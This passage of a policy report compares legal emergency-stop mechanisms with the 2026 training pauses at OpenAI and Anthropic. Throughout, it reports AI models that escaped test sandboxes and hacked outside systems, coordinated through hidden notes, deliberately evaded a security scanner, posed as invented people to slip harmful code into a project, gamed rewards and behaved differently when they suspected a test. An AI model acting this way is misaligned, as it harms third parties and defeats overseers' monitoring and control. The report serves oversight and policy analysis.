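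The criticism of the thresholds applies almost as much to the FRONTIER Act, which uses nearly the same numbers. The more important difference is that Anthropic's draft has no provisional stage. In the earlier worked example, a 14-day stop was worthwhile if the chance of a real hazard was above 2 percent. If a judge wanted proof that a catastrophe was likely, as the Supreme Court requires for a preliminary injunction, the government would have to show a chance of more than 50 percent before it could stop the model for even a day.

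Going to court first can be quick, since judges can issue restraining orders within hours without hearing from the other side. Congress could keep Anthropic's independent judge and still have two tiers by letting the judge order a 14-day suspension on reasonable grounds and a longer one only on stronger evidence.

In September, Senate negotiators were considering the opposite order, in which the government could block the release of a model it judged unsafe and the company could then challenge the decision in federal court (Stan, 2026, *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*, citing a Reuters report). The negotiators, led by Senators John Thune, Ted Cruz and Amy Klobuchar, had not yet published a text and were still discussing how much power the government should have.

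| Proposal | What must exist first | Who can stop the work | How a court becomes involved |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Kill Switch Act | An incident that has occurred | Secretary of Homeland Security | The company has 60 days to ask for review |
| California, emergency order | A credible reason to see an imminent threat | The state | The order lasts until a court reviews it |
| Anthropic's draft | An imminent catastrophic risk, shown to a judge | A federal judge | The judge decides before the stop |
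| Senate talks, September | A model judged unsafe | The federal government | The company can sue after the decision |

Requiring the government to sue before a shutdown protects a company from losing weeks of work to an official's mistake, while requiring the company to sue to lift one protects the public during those weeks. The choice matters most when the evidence is weak, because the side that has to convince the judge will usually lose.

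### An emergency power that starts before the tests

In November, Representatives Sara Jacobs, Celeste Maloy and Don Beyer published an outline of the SAFE AI Act, a bipartisan bill that would set federal safety requirements for the most advanced AI. *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (Office of Congresswoman Sara Jacobs, 2026) describes "targeted emergency authority" to stop models that pose a "serious and immediate danger". Jacobs argues that no industry is allowed to police itself and that people's safety should not depend on a company's promise. Maloy wants companies to show that they have done the necessary work before powerful systems are widely used.

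"Serious" is a lower bar than "catastrophic", so this power might cover dangers too small for the FRONTIER Act. The announcement does not specify how much evidence the government would need or how long a stop could last.

The sponsors released a discussion draft on 2 December, according to Targeted News Service. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) calls it the strongest of three serious federal bills on frontier AI. The bill would place government evaluators inside AI companies to test models before internal use and before release. The Secretary of Commerce could block the release of a model that seemed unacceptably dangerous, and a government testing body could limit how fast a company's models gained capabilities.

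The emergency orders would be available almost immediately, while most of the other measures would take effect only after 18 months. It makes sense not to delay an emergency power until a new inspection system is ready. But if the embedded evaluators are among the delayed measures, for the first 18 months the Secretary could stop a model but would have no reliable way to find out whether the stop was justified. Once in place, the evaluators could make short stops much more useful, because they would already know the model and have access to it, so they could start testing on the first day.

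The other two bills that Hashim and colleagues discuss are a revised FRONTIER Act, which Representative Lori Trahan has introduced without her original Republican partner formally on the bill, and Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act. Schiff's bill would require developers to get approval before releasing an advanced model, so the government could keep a model off the market without evidence of danger. None of the three bills would override stronger state laws, so if Congress and California each created an emergency power, a company could get permission to resume from one government while still under an order from the other.

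### Provisional bans in Europe

Article 79 of the EU AI Act, a 2024 law, lets national authorities restrict or ban AI systems that threaten people's health, safety or fundamental rights. It has applied since 2 August 2026 and covers finished systems, such as software that ranks job applicants, rather than the underlying models.

Suppose a French authority has "sufficient reason" to think that a hiring program discriminates against women. The authority must first evaluate whether the program complies with the Act. If it doesn't, the authority tells the company to fix, withdraw or recall it within a set period of no more than 15 working days. If the company doesn't, the authority must take provisional measures, such as banning sales in France, and then notify the European Commission and the other member states.

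If none of them objects within three months, the ban counts as justified under the Act. The period is 30 days if the company has broken one of the Act's outright prohibitions, such as the one on certain kinds of social scoring. If someone does object, the Commission has six months from the notification, or 60 days for a prohibited practice, to decide whether the ban was justified. If the Commission decides it was, the other member states must act against the program too; otherwise, France must withdraw the ban.

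"Provisional" therefore means something different here than in a two-tier stop. The French authority completes its evaluation and finds a breach before the ban begins, so the ban does not rest on preliminary evidence. The later review is about whether other governments accept that finding, and nobody has to produce stronger evidence. If nobody objects, the ban becomes more secure, whereas a provisional order under the FRONTIER Act would end if the Secretary stayed silent.

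The EU has used almost the same procedure for toys and other products. A dangerous product stays off the shelves even if the other 26 governments are too busy to reply, and a government with a better laboratory, or evidence from its own market, can correct a mistaken ban. But other governments have little reason to investigate a ban on a small company's product, so three months without an objection is weak evidence that the ban was right. An objection from the company does not stop the three-month period, but the company has separate rights to be heard and to appeal.

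A national authority cannot ban a program for breaking a requirement of the Act that is not yet in force. In November 2025, the Commission proposed delaying the requirements for high-risk systems, which include hiring programs, by up to 16 months for most uses.

The Commission has separate powers over general-purpose models, which can perform many different tasks, and exercises them through its AI Office. Since August 2026, it has been able to require a developer to comply with its duties, or to restrict, withdraw or recall a model. It can also require measures to reduce a risk if an evaluation has raised "serious and substantiated concern" about a large-scale danger in the EU. It may first open a structured discussion with the developer, and it can make any promises the developer offers binding. Articles 79 and 81, which set the three-month clock and provide for review by other governments,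 do not apply to these decisions.

If a company builds a chatbot on its own general-purpose model, the AI Office can supervise the chatbot as well. But the Act generally exempts research, testing and development before a product reaches the market, so a national authority could not use Article 79 to halt the training run in the opening example.

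## Training pauses at OpenAI and Anthropic

OpenAI and Anthropic both paused some of their AI training in the summer of 2026, after their models gained unauthorized access to other organizations' computers. OpenAI paused again in September. The pauses were voluntary, so each company decided for itself what evidence to act on, and each resumed when it was satisfied with its repairs. Neither announced a deadline for showing that the danger was real. Outsiders could check little of the repair work before training restarted.

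### The Hugging Face breach

In July 2026, OpenAI's models broke out of a test of their hacking skills. The company had reduced their safeguards to measure their full capabilities. OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* explains that the models bypassed the controls isolating them, then compromised parts of the company's research infrastructure and the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. Nobody had told them to attack Hugging Face. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks*, reports that they also hacked four other services, which OpenAI had not named.

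OpenAI staff said at a security conference on 5 August that the agents had worked together for months before the hack, leaving each other notes on a message board that employees didn't know about. Hugging Face's chief executive, Clem Delangue, told Fortune that checking agents' logs closely is "101 of agent monitoring". OpenAI later said it had always monitored its agents closely, but only in its highest-risk work.

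Redwood Research, an outside group that OpenAI brought in after the breach, attributed the behaviour to a pursuit of high scores rather than a longer-term scheme (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic pauses some AI training following rogue agent hacks*). This helps explain why the later pauses focused on reinforcement learning. A model that learns from rewards can learn to get them by cheating, and more training of the same kind may reinforce that behaviour.

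### What OpenAI stopped

Immediately after the breach, OpenAI stopped running its frontier models in research clusters wherever they could execute code or use tools that reached the internet. It restored a more limited way to execute code fairly quickly, then reviewed the stopped jobs one at a time to decide which could safely resume.

OpenAI gave another reason to slow down on 7 August, when it said after testing its next model, Astra, that it "cannot rule out" that the model had reached the Critical level for cybersecurity, according to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities*. OpenAI paused internal work on Astra that did not meet stricter security requirements, and voluntarily told the White House that it planned to delay the release. Astra was not involved in the Hugging Face breach.

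On 18 August, OpenAI disclosed that it had also paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for release. During that time it hardened its research environments, attacked them to look for weaknesses, and extended its monitoring. Its largest planned training run was still on hold. Before going ahead, OpenAI wanted smaller runs and tests to produce more evidence of *alignment*, meaning that the model behaves as its developers intend.

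| What OpenAI stopped | How long | What ended the stop |
|---|---|---|
| Frontier models in research clusters, if they could execute code or reach the internet | Different for each job | New controls on that job |
| Reinforcement learning on the latest models intended for release | Two weeks | OpenAI gave only the length and the work done meanwhile |
| The largest planned training run | Until 28 August | More evidence of alignment, by the August account; new safety and security requirements, by the September one |
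| Astra work below the new security standard | Different for each job | Moving the job to a more secure environment |
| All training, evaluation and tool use of the most capable models | 20 September to 1 October | A confirmed repair and more adversarial testing |

OpenAI defined one stop in August by time and another by evidence. A pause of fixed length is easy to plan around because engineers know when they will need the computers again, but it can end before anyone learns whether the model is safe. OpenAI didn't say in its announcement whether it chose the two weeks in advance or only counted them afterwards, so it's unclear whether a bad result on day 13 would have prolonged the pause.

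The hold on the largest run had the opposite weakness. It could last as long as the question stayed open, but almost any new test could meet the standard of "more evidence". OpenAI did not say which behaviour it needed to see, how often, or who would judge it.

Holding the large run, the riskiest step, while continuing the smaller ones was still sensible. The smaller runs could show how the next model was likely to behave, which would help OpenAI decide whether to end the hold. If the company had frozen everything, it would have had to make that decision later with no more evidence than it had in August. OpenAI also moved safety and alignment work to the secure environments first.

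The announcement doesn't name the people who made these decisions. Under OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, a Safety Advisory Group recommends safeguards, the company's leaders approve or reject its recommendations, and a committee of the board oversees their decisions. All three are part of OpenAI, and the leaders who can reject a recommendation are also responsible for the company's sales. OpenAI was preparing for an expected stock market listing at the time.

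Experts told Fortune that the computing OpenAI used to investigate the hack probably cost between $4 million and $15 million. OpenAI acknowledged great cost and delay to its research but gave no total. Its new monitoring adds roughly 20 percent to the computing used by the work it covers. Over a year, that equals what the work would otherwise use in 73 days, so this permanent safeguard may cost the company more than the two-week pause did.

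### Restarting with a Critical model

OpenAI restarted the large run on 28 August. On 1 September it announced that Astra did meet the Critical threshold, which confirmed the suspicion that had slowed the work, but OpenAI continued anyway.

The framework allows work on a model with dangerous capabilities to continue, provided that safeguards sufficiently minimize the risk. American regulators likewise ended the Johnson & Johnson vaccine pause even as the evidence of harm grew, because the benefits were larger. OpenAI's case for continuing depended instead on whether its safeguards worked.

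OpenAI got some encouraging results from its tests of Astra. It took the hardest tasks from the evaluation behind the Hugging Face breach and added "honeypots", tempting fake targets in the surrounding systems. An older model, GPT-5.6 Sol, tried to get into them in 56 percent of the tests, while Astra never did. In another test, Astra never tried to get around an automatic reviewer that had refused one of its commands.

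However, OpenAI ran these tests itself, on the version of Astra it was about to release. The paused run was meant to train future versions, whose behaviour could change as training continued.

The company's explanation had changed too. In August, OpenAI was waiting for more evidence of alignment before restarting the run. In September, it said it had restarted the run after putting new safety and security requirements in place for the training environment. It may well have also had the evidence by then, but a secure environment limits the damage a badly behaved model can do, whereas alignment makes the model less likely to try. OpenAI did not say in either announcement what result would have kept the run on hold. On 1 September, it was still holding back some smaller experimental runs.

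In a separate case, OpenAI paused its own employees' use of a new model designed to work for long periods. The model had deliberately tried to get around a security scanner, and its reasoning stated this intent. OpenAI observed that each step could look acceptable even when the whole sequence produced a result nobody would have approved. The company rebuilt its safeguards to follow whole sequences of actions and turned the incidents into new tests. Here too, OpenAI paused to make a repair rather than to conduct a longer investigation of whether the model was dangerous.

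### Eleven days in September

On 20 September, an OpenAI model in training was practising web searches. It was supposed to have access only to a stored copy of the web, but it found a gap in the domain-name filter and reached a public chatbot. OpenAI stopped the run, then paused all other training, evaluation and tool-based use of its most capable models, IANS reported.

The wider stop made sense because other runs could have had the same gap, and testing the one model would not have shown whether another model could exploit it. OpenAI therefore had to stop the work that the suspected gap could affect, even though only one model had done anything wrong.

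The company's safety case, written beforehand, assumed that the model could not reach the live internet and that monitoring would detect any attempt that succeeded. The first assumption was false. EconoTimes' *OpenAI tightens model safeguards after security incident* (2026) reports that monitors detected the access, so the second apparently held. A failed assumption is a useful trigger for a stop because staff can check it in the network records without agreeing on what the model intended.

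While the pause was still in force, OpenAI said it would resume training after confirming the repair and completing more adversarial testing. These conditions were much clearer than August's "more evidence", although the company did not say how much testing would be enough. It ended the pause on 1 October. OpenAI published its account of the testing and the new controls, *Securing our frontier model training environment*, on 23 October, so outsiders could not examine the work until three weeks after training had resumed.

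The incident also raises doubts about the August repairs. OpenAI had said it was designing its network controls so that one compromised job could not reach the internet without permission, but in September a single gap in a filter was enough to allow it. The company had only started to introduce the new requirements in August, so the incident does not prove that a longer pause would have prevented it. Another month would have helped only if someone had used it to test that filter.

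TechSpot's *OpenAI pauses training after a model escaped containment* (2026) also reported that OpenAI's kill switch had failed. A decision to stop has little effect if the stop command doesn't work, and OpenAI gave that problem more attention in its next set of rules.

### OpenAI's November rules

OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published on 18 November, describes the safety reviews that a model and its safeguards must pass before the model moves from research to use by employees, and again before release. OpenAI has also introduced safety cases. On 28 September, when these were still an aspiration, OpenAI conceded that it would be hard to make them as rigorous for AI as for aviation or nuclear power.

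OpenAI reviews a model before employees can use it and again before a public release. In the first review, it tests whether the model behaves as intended and whether the monitors can detect unsafe actions. In the second, it does further safety tests and examines the alerts from internal use, and outside parties test its most capable models. EconoTimes reports that OpenAI held back several models, including GPT-6.1 Astra, when it needed more time to meet its standards.

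A building inspector can compare steel bars with a drawing, but a reviewer of an AI model has to judge what the model might do in untested situations. At a nuclear site, the inspector also cannot be the person who tied the bars, and EconoTimes's account includes no similar rule about who reviews a model.

OpenAI has also tightened the rules for work in progress. It now trains research models without live internet access and has teams of its own models try to break out. If a model reaches the internet anyway, the system alerts security staff and pauses the work automatically. A system called Control Room can stop a research model's output within 35 seconds of an instruction to halt the job. If Control Room becomes unavailable, output from frontier research models stops, so a model could not keep itself running by disabling Control Room.

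| Rule | What starts the stop | Deadline | If nobody acts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Security alerts, August | A likely violation of a critical boundary that staff cannot dismiss | 30 minutes to dismiss the alert | Not stated; staff are expected to pause the work |
| Internet access, November | A model reaches the internet | None reported for resuming | The pause is automatic |
| Halt orders, November | An instruction to halt a job | 35 seconds to stop the output | Output also stops if Control Room is unavailable |
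| Reviews, November | A model is ready for wider use | None reported for the review | The model stays at its current stage |

Two of these rules have a clear standard for what triggers them. The August rule requires an alert that staff cannot dismiss, and the rule on internet access requires only a recorded event. EconoTimes gives the speed of halt orders but not who may issue them or what evidence they require.

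The deadlines all concern how fast work must stop. Neither EconoTimes's report nor OpenAI's full August announcement includes a deadline for deciding whether a stop should continue. Without one, a stop does not expire, so there is no default outcome at expiry. If a monitor pauses a run at night and the investigation takes two weeks, it is unclear from these rules whether someone must justify the second week.

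OpenAI may not need a deadline to make it restart, because idle computers and waiting customers already put it under pressure. The mine inspectors who held an air compressor for 37 days were under no such pressure. The greater risk for a company is that it will restart too soon, and the reviews and safety cases could help prevent that if they set firm requirements. A review date would still be useful for smaller pauses. An experiment that few people care about could stay paused for months because nobody has time to look at it.

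### Safeguards "just in case" at Anthropic

Anthropic used the "cannot rule it out" standard more than a year before OpenAI applied it to Astra. When Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 in May 2025, it added stricter safeguards against theft of the model and against its use to help make chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. Anthropic had not established that the model was dangerous enough to need these safeguards, but it could not rule this out as it had for earlier models.

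Anthropic called its use of stricter safeguards for Opus 4 provisional, and said it could remove or adjust them if more study showed that the model was below the threshold. The burden of proof was therefore on whoever wanted weaker safeguards, and Opus 4 would keep the stricter ones if the question was never settled.

That rule would be severe for a training run, but it's reasonable here because nothing had to stop. Anthropic could still sell Opus 4, and most customers had no reason to ask it about nerve agents. The main drawbacks were the engineering work and the occasional refusal of a legitimate question. By the earlier threshold calculation, a precaution with such small drawbacks is worthwhile even if the chance of danger is very small.

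TNW's *OpenAI is slowing down its next model over ‘critical’ cyber risk* compares how OpenAI handled Astra with how Anthropic handled biology. Both companies acted on incomplete tests, but OpenAI also delayed development. A delay sets a company back far more than adding a filter does, so OpenAI had more reason to find out quickly whether it was right.

### The promise Anthropic withdrew

Anthropic had also promised to pause the training of powerful models if their capabilities outgrew its ability to control them. It withdrew that promise in February 2026, when it updated its Responsible Scaling Policy, its rules for managing severe risks. Anthropic argues in the updated policy that if one developer paused to add safeguards while others carried on without strong ones, this "could result in a world that is less safe".

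The argument is plausible for a long pause. If the most careful developer stops for a year, a less careful one could take the lead, and the world would get the dangerous model anyway. The argument is much weaker for a two-week pause. In Gan's model, described earlier, a two-week stop reduces a leading developer's lead by about 4 percent. A developer that is level with its rivals has no lead to lose, but even then, a two-week delay would rarely decide who builds the most powerful systems.

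TNW calls the practice of pausing fragile and says it has no referee. A promise to pause helps precisely when a company would otherwise be tempted to continue, and Anthropic now has to decide under pressure each time. Its stated reason is safety, not profit, but a company that simply wanted to avoid an expensive pause could give the same reason, and outsiders would struggle to tell the difference. Every developer could also cite the others as a reason to continue, in which case nobody would ever pause.

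Anthropic could have narrowed the promise instead of withdrawing it. For example, it could have kept the promise for short pauses, or promised a long pause if its main rivals did the same. It has since supported the second idea in general terms. In June, according to Axios, it called for a global pause in AI development. At the end of August it wrote that the world would benefit from a "lawful, verifiable, effective mechanism for coordinated pacing". Its draft federal bill, described in the previous section, came in October.

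OpenAI has reached a similar position. *OpenAI proposes shared safety checks before labs build more capable AI* (2026), a December summary of a company post, reports that OpenAI wants developers to show that their safeguards are adequate before a model passes each of a series of agreed thresholds. It also says that OpenAI described its own pause as a competitive disadvantage. But OpenAI did not specify where the thresholds would be or what a developer would have to show to pass one, so nobody can tell how often the rule would stop a developer.

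### What Anthropic stopped in 2026

Anthropic interrupted its work several times in 2026, although it had no general commitment to pause. Its *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes three of these interruptions.

In February, Anthropic discarded three days of training on a model called Mythos Preview. The model had started writing notes to "the reviewer" on tasks that didn't mention one, and it was adding more and more disclaimers to earn a reward meant for honesty. Anthropic went back to a copy saved before these habits appeared, changed the training tasks and resumed training. A pause alone would have kept the habits from getting worse but would not have removed them.

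In April, Anthropic froze all changes to its production *reinforcement learning environments*, the tasks and simulated workplaces in which a model earns rewards. It had been building them faster than it could check them. It had also accidentally trained some models on their own written reasoning, which could teach a model to hide its reasoning. The freeze lasted about a month, and Anthropic found problems in more than 10 percent of the environments. Each of those had to be fixed and recertified before it could be used in training again.

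At about the same time, Anthropic moved roughly 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy work and stopped developing most new features. At the start, it set strict criteria that each team had to meet before returning to its old job. These criteria are release conditions in the sense used here. Most teams had met them by early summer, but Anthropic has not published them, so outsiders cannot judge how strict they were.

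The third interruption was the training pause that Anthropic disclosed on 31 August. On 30 July, it had reported three incidents in which Claude models got into real computer systems during a hacking test. The outside company running the test had left the internet connection open by mistake. On 4 August, the UK AI Security Institute, a government testing body, reported a separate case in its own tests.

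eWeek's *Anthropic Keeps Latest Claude Model From UK Pre-Release Testing* gives the institute's figures. It recorded 19 unauthorized actions in 10 of its 122 test runs, and 17 of the 19 involved Claude Mythos 5. In one case, an agent tried to slip harmful code into a genuine open-source project, posing as people it had invented to win the maintainer's approval. A human rejected the code, and investigators found no real-world harm. The institute had deliberately switched off the usual safeguards and allowed internet access.

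Anthropic paused outside groups' hacking tests of its unreleased models and briefly paused its own. It also stopped using its higher-risk reinforcement learning environments on those models for several weeks. During those weeks, it built a monitor that looks for attempts to escape or probe the test environment. In Anthropic's own hacking tests, the monitor blocks such an action before it happens, ends the task and alerts a person. For training, Anthropic had to modify the monitor so that the model wouldn't be rewarded for learning to evade it.

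Most of the training had resumed by 31 August. Some environments remained paused until a person could review them, and others until the monitor was improved. Anthropic could thus restart the work it understood without waiting for the hardest cases. OpenAI had done the same when it restored its research jobs one at a time after the breach.

The company also published evidence that these environments deserved attention. It deliberately trained a model on 80 real environments in which cheating was possible. In simulations, the model tended to break out of its test environment, attack other systems and tamper with its own rewards. The same model before this training did not behave nearly as badly, and neither did several of Anthropic's public models. The experiment used environments chosen for their flaws, so it can't show how dangerous an ordinary training run is. But it suggests that a pause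 to remove the worst environments would address a real problem.

Anthropic found that its reviewers had sometimes dismissed warnings about an environment as false, and the flawed environment had stayed in use longer than it should have. The company is now making warnings harder to dismiss. A rule that stops work on weak evidence would not have helped in those cases, because the reviewers had the evidence and dismissed it.

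### Comparing the two companies

| | OpenAI, July and August | Anthropic, August |
|---|---|---|
| What prompted the pause | Models escaped a test and broke into other companies' systems; Astra might be Critical | Models reached real systems during outside tests |
| What training stopped | Reinforcement learning on the latest models intended for release, and the largest planned run | Higher-risk reinforcement learning environments for unreleased models |
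| How long | Two weeks, and longer for the largest run | Several weeks, and longer for some environments |
| When the public heard | 18 August, with the largest run still on hold | 31 August, with most of the training running again |
| Outside help | METR and Redwood Research | A METR review planned |

OpenAI's announced pause covered a whole kind of training on its newest models. Anthropic's covered only part of that kind but may have lasted longer. Nolan writes that Anthropic paused training of unreleased models for several weeks, but Anthropic's own account is limited to the higher-risk environments. Neither company has said how much computing or staff time it gave up, so it is unclear which made the larger sacrifice.

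OpenAI also had more to fix. Its models had used an unknown software flaw to escape a sealed environment, and they had been cooperating unnoticed for months. The connection was already open for Anthropic's models, so they had not broken out. Anthropic did not treat this as a full excuse, because it thought the models had explained away signs that the systems were real and had been willing to do harm to solve a narrow task.

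The timing of Anthropic's disclosure deserves more criticism than the size of its pause. On 14 August, Anthropic published a 186-page report on its models' risks. It said it would not need to pause its most capable models if it followed the safeguards in that report, according to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff*. Four days later, OpenAI announced its pause, and Axios presented the two companies as publicly diverging. But Anthropic had probably already stopped its riskier environments, since it stopped them after the July incidents and kept them stopped for several weeks. The public didn't learn of this until the end of August.

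Both statements can be true, because stopping some environments is not the same as pausing a whole model. Still, Anthropic's statement was misleading about how the company was responding. In the report, Anthropic had also raised its estimate of the risk from misaligned models in high-stakes situations from "very low" to "low", partly because of recent security incidents, as Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026) reported. Readers who knew about the partial pause could have judged much better what "low" meant in practice.

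OpenAI was quicker to disclose, at least after the breach. It announced the Astra slowdown on the day it decided the model might be Critical, and it announced the September pause while that pause was still in force. Anthropic, though, was more candid in its August post about its earlier mistakes, including the dismissed warnings and the accidental training on written reasoning.

### Did the pauses go far enough?

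Helen Toner, a former OpenAI board member, welcomed the August pause and thought it could guide the handling of later safety concerns. In Toner's view, pacing means that a developer takes enough time to meet reasonable safety standards, whether by choice or because it is required to, rather than delaying for a fixed period. By that definition, OpenAI's hold on its largest run was a better example of pacing than the two-week pause, provided that the company knew what standard it was waiting to meet.

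Andrew Freedman, who runs the AI safety nonprofit Fathom, called OpenAI's effort legitimate but doubted that anyone could predict how long such efforts would last. He said that would depend on the market and on how hard it was for a company to verify alignment internally. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI employee who co-founded Guidelight AI Standards, told Fortune that the changes were a good first step. He wanted "predictable, verifiable pacing across the frontier, not just ad hoc decisions to slow down", and said serious preventative controls still seemed to be missing.

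The September incident somewhat supports Adler's point about controls, since it happened less than a month after OpenAI restarted its large run under stricter requirements. It's less clear that the pauses were too short. A longer pause in August would have left more time for repairs, but OpenAI would still have had to find the gap.

Anthropic made the main argument that a pause could be unnecessary, saying in August that its safeguards were enough, but its own partial pause makes that argument harder to accept in full. Denis Newman-Griffis of the University of Sheffield raised a different objection in the Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to news that Open AI has halted roll out*, published in September after OpenAI withheld a new model. Newman-Griffis argued that slowing development "isn't the point" and that governments should set clear, enforceable rules instead.

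Other academics in the same collection supported OpenAI's decision but wanted someone else to check it. Fazl Barez of the University of Oxford called for independent oversight and a way to find out how the company had decided. Andrea Baronchelli of City St George's, University of London, thought OpenAI was right to withhold a model that had failed its safety threshold, but noted that the published information did not show how likely the model was to cause harm. These comments about a delayed release apply at least as much to a training pause, since outsiders can eventually test a released model but may never see one still in training.

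Forlini similarly argued that it was difficult to say whether the August safeguards were adequate, because OpenAI had not yet published a full technical account of the breach. By 1 September, two independent organizations had released their own analyses of what went wrong, according to Axios' *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (2026). Investigating a past incident helps show whether a company is fixing the right problem, but it can't confirm that a particular training run stopped, or that the company had the evidence it wanted when the run started again.

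More than 1,100 employees of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta have asked the US government to help build a mechanism that could slow frontier AI development if necessary. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, signed the letter, and both companies endorsed it. In November, California sued OpenAI over at least 80 incidents in which the company's agents had escaped testing environments, EconoTimes reported. The state asked a court to order safeguards.

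## What the cases share and what a developer's rule would need

Most of the stops described so far can begin on weak evidence, but few of them need stronger evidence to continue.

| Case | Trigger standard | Sustaining standard | First deadline | Default at expiry | Burden of proof | Renewal rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear hold point | None; work stops at a marked step | None | None | No expiry | Whoever wants to continue | None |
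| Ontario work refusal | Reason to believe the task is dangerous | Reasonable grounds, after the supervisor investigates | None | No expiry | The worker gives grounds, then an inspector decides | None |
| Mine accident order | An accident | None stated | None | No expiry | The mine operator, in practice | None |
| FDA clinical hold | Unreasonable risk, or too little information to judge it | No higher standard | None for the hold itself | No expiry | The sponsor | None |
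| Court restraining order | Sworn facts clearly showing immediate, irreparable harm | Likely harm and likely success in the lawsuit, after a hearing | 14 days | Work resumes | Whoever wants the stop | One extension for good cause, longer only with consent |
| SEC trading suspension | The SEC's belief that investors need protection | None; the SEC must use another procedure | 10 business days | The suspension ends | The company, if it wants an early end | No renewal for the same circumstances |
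| WTO provisional ban | A sign of risk, but too little evidence to assess it | Continued investigation, then a risk assessment once the evidence allows one | A "reasonable period" | The ban continues | The government must investigate; another country must sue | None |
| FRONTIER Act (bill) | A preliminary determination of imminent catastrophic risk | A written finding of the same risk | 45 days | Work resumes | The Secretary of Commerce, at the hearing | 90 days at a time, with a new finding |
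| AI Kill Switch Act (bill) | An incident | None | None | No expiry | The company, if it wants the order lifted | None |
| OpenAI's September 2026 pause | A model reached the live internet | None announced | None announced | No expiry | Whoever wanted to resume | None announced |

The evidence threshold rises most clearly for restraining orders. A judge can issue one after hearing only one side, but the person seeking it must then persuade a judge with the other side present. In Ontario, a worker's grounds must similarly still hold after the supervisor's explanation. Under the FRONTIER Act, the Secretary would have to replace a preliminary determination with a written finding, although the bill leaves so much undefined that both could rest on the same evidence. Under the WTO rule, by contrast, a government must look for the missing evidence to keep its ban, and needs a full risk assessment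 only once there is enough evidence for one.

Clinical holds, hold points and mine accident orders mainly shift the burden to whoever wants to resume.

The SEC cannot extend a suspension by proving more, so its rule has a firm deadline but no second tier of evidence. The AI Kill Switch Act and OpenAI's September pause have neither a firm deadline nor a second tier.

### Why the rules differ

Much of the difference seems to come from whom a wrong stop harms. If a judge wrongly closes a quarry, the company loses money, so the first order is short and the judge can require security. A trading suspension prevents the investors it is meant to protect from selling their shares, and it is also short. A clinical hold mostly harms the sponsor, while lifting one wrongly could injure a patient, so the FDA can keep it in force until the sponsor answers.

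How quickly facts emerge also matters. Both sides of the quarry dispute can bring a geologist to a hearing within two weeks. Finding out whether traces of a hormone in beef cause cancer takes longer, so the WTO deadline extends to allow for it. If one side holds the evidence, as a drug company does, a stop that expired automatically would reward that side for withholding it.

None of this explains the mine agency's long hold on M-Class's air compressor, but the agency lost nothing by the delay and had no deadline for justifying it.

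Like a drug sponsor, an AI developer holds nearly all the evidence, and people outside the company could suffer if it restarts work too early. But a sponsor has to satisfy the FDA, whereas a developer that stops its own work pays for the stop, gathers the evidence and judges it itself. The developer will be tempted to restart early, so its rule needs a reviewer who gains nothing from the restart. The rule may also need a deadline, depending on how soon the facts about an AI hazard emerge.

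### How quickly evidence arrives

A full evaluation usually takes longer than two weeks, as the European code of practice and METR's testing of GPT-5 both suggest. After an alarm, though, investigators can ask narrower questions, some of which they can answer quickly. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) once gave a model a hacking task that a configuration mistake had made impossible. UK AISI reports that the model ran code on an outside service to try to get into the institute's evaluation systems, and set off a security alert. Investigators could learn that this had happened without studying the model.

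Other incidents go unnoticed for months. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes how a Claude model got into another organization's real systems in January 2026. The company found the incident only in August. Its first search covered about 141,000 transcripts, the records of what the models did, but missed the set that contained this incident. Staff came across that set while collecting material for METR. Anthropic then scanned about 481 million transcripts, had Claude review the 9.2 million that the scan flagged, and found no other case as serious.

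It can take even longer to work out why a model misbehaved than to discover that it did. In July 2026, Claude Mythos 5 took the unauthorized actions described earlier in AISI's hacking test. The institute's analysis of the model's behaviour and Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) both appeared on 23 October, at least 12 weeks later. Reports take time to write and check, so the researchers probably had useful answers earlier, but they are unlikely to have had them within two weeks.

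A two-week pause can therefore often show whether an event happened and whether a repair works, but will rarely show what the model would do in other situations.

Outside evaluators also need access before they can start. In Souly, Kirk and colleagues' *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (2026), the UK AI Security Institute could read the full reasoning of Anthropic's models but not that of GPT-5. Developers can also withhold a model altogether. Anthropic released Mythos 5.1 without submitting it to the institute, the first time it had bypassed the institute, according to Jones's *Anthropic did not submit Mythos 5.1 to UK AI Security Institute* (2026). The institute did test the next version, Mythos 5.2, before release. A developer that wants an outside opinion within 14 days should sign the contracts and decide what the evaluators may read before any alarm.

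### Models that suspect a test

A clean test result is less reassuring if the model behaved well only because it suspected it was being tested. UK AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026), published on 2 December, warns that several properties that let people monitor AI systems are weakening. In one pre-release test, Mythos 5.2 considered whether it was being evaluated in 96 percent of runs, according to 凤凰网's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news report on the findings. Google's Gemini 4 Argon wrote in its reasoning that evaluators were reading it. Chow's *Like US models, Chinese AI is learning to ‘game’ safety tests* (2026) reported that Chinese models went from almost no awareness of being tested to nearly the level of American models in a few months.

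A model that suspects it is being tested can still behave as it otherwise would, and researchers disagree about how often suspicion changes behaviour. In peralice's *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (2026), Anthropic's Fable 5.2 cheated in 34 percent of runs on a task that tempted it to cheat. The rate fell to 7 percent when the prompt began with a line saying the task was part of a benchmark of agent behaviour. The older Fable 5.1's rate fell only from 57 to 53 percent. The experiment took only a couple of days, and its author calls it very tentative.

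By contrast, *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness* (Hsu and Arnesen, 2026), from OpenAI, found that all six models it studied made worse decisions in safety tests than in similar situations in real use. Telling a model that it was being evaluated made no significant difference. Telling it the evaluation's purpose changed its results substantially, in one direction if the stated purpose was right and in the other if it was wrong. This might explain the drop for Fable 5.2, because the added line told the model both that it was in a test and what the test measured.

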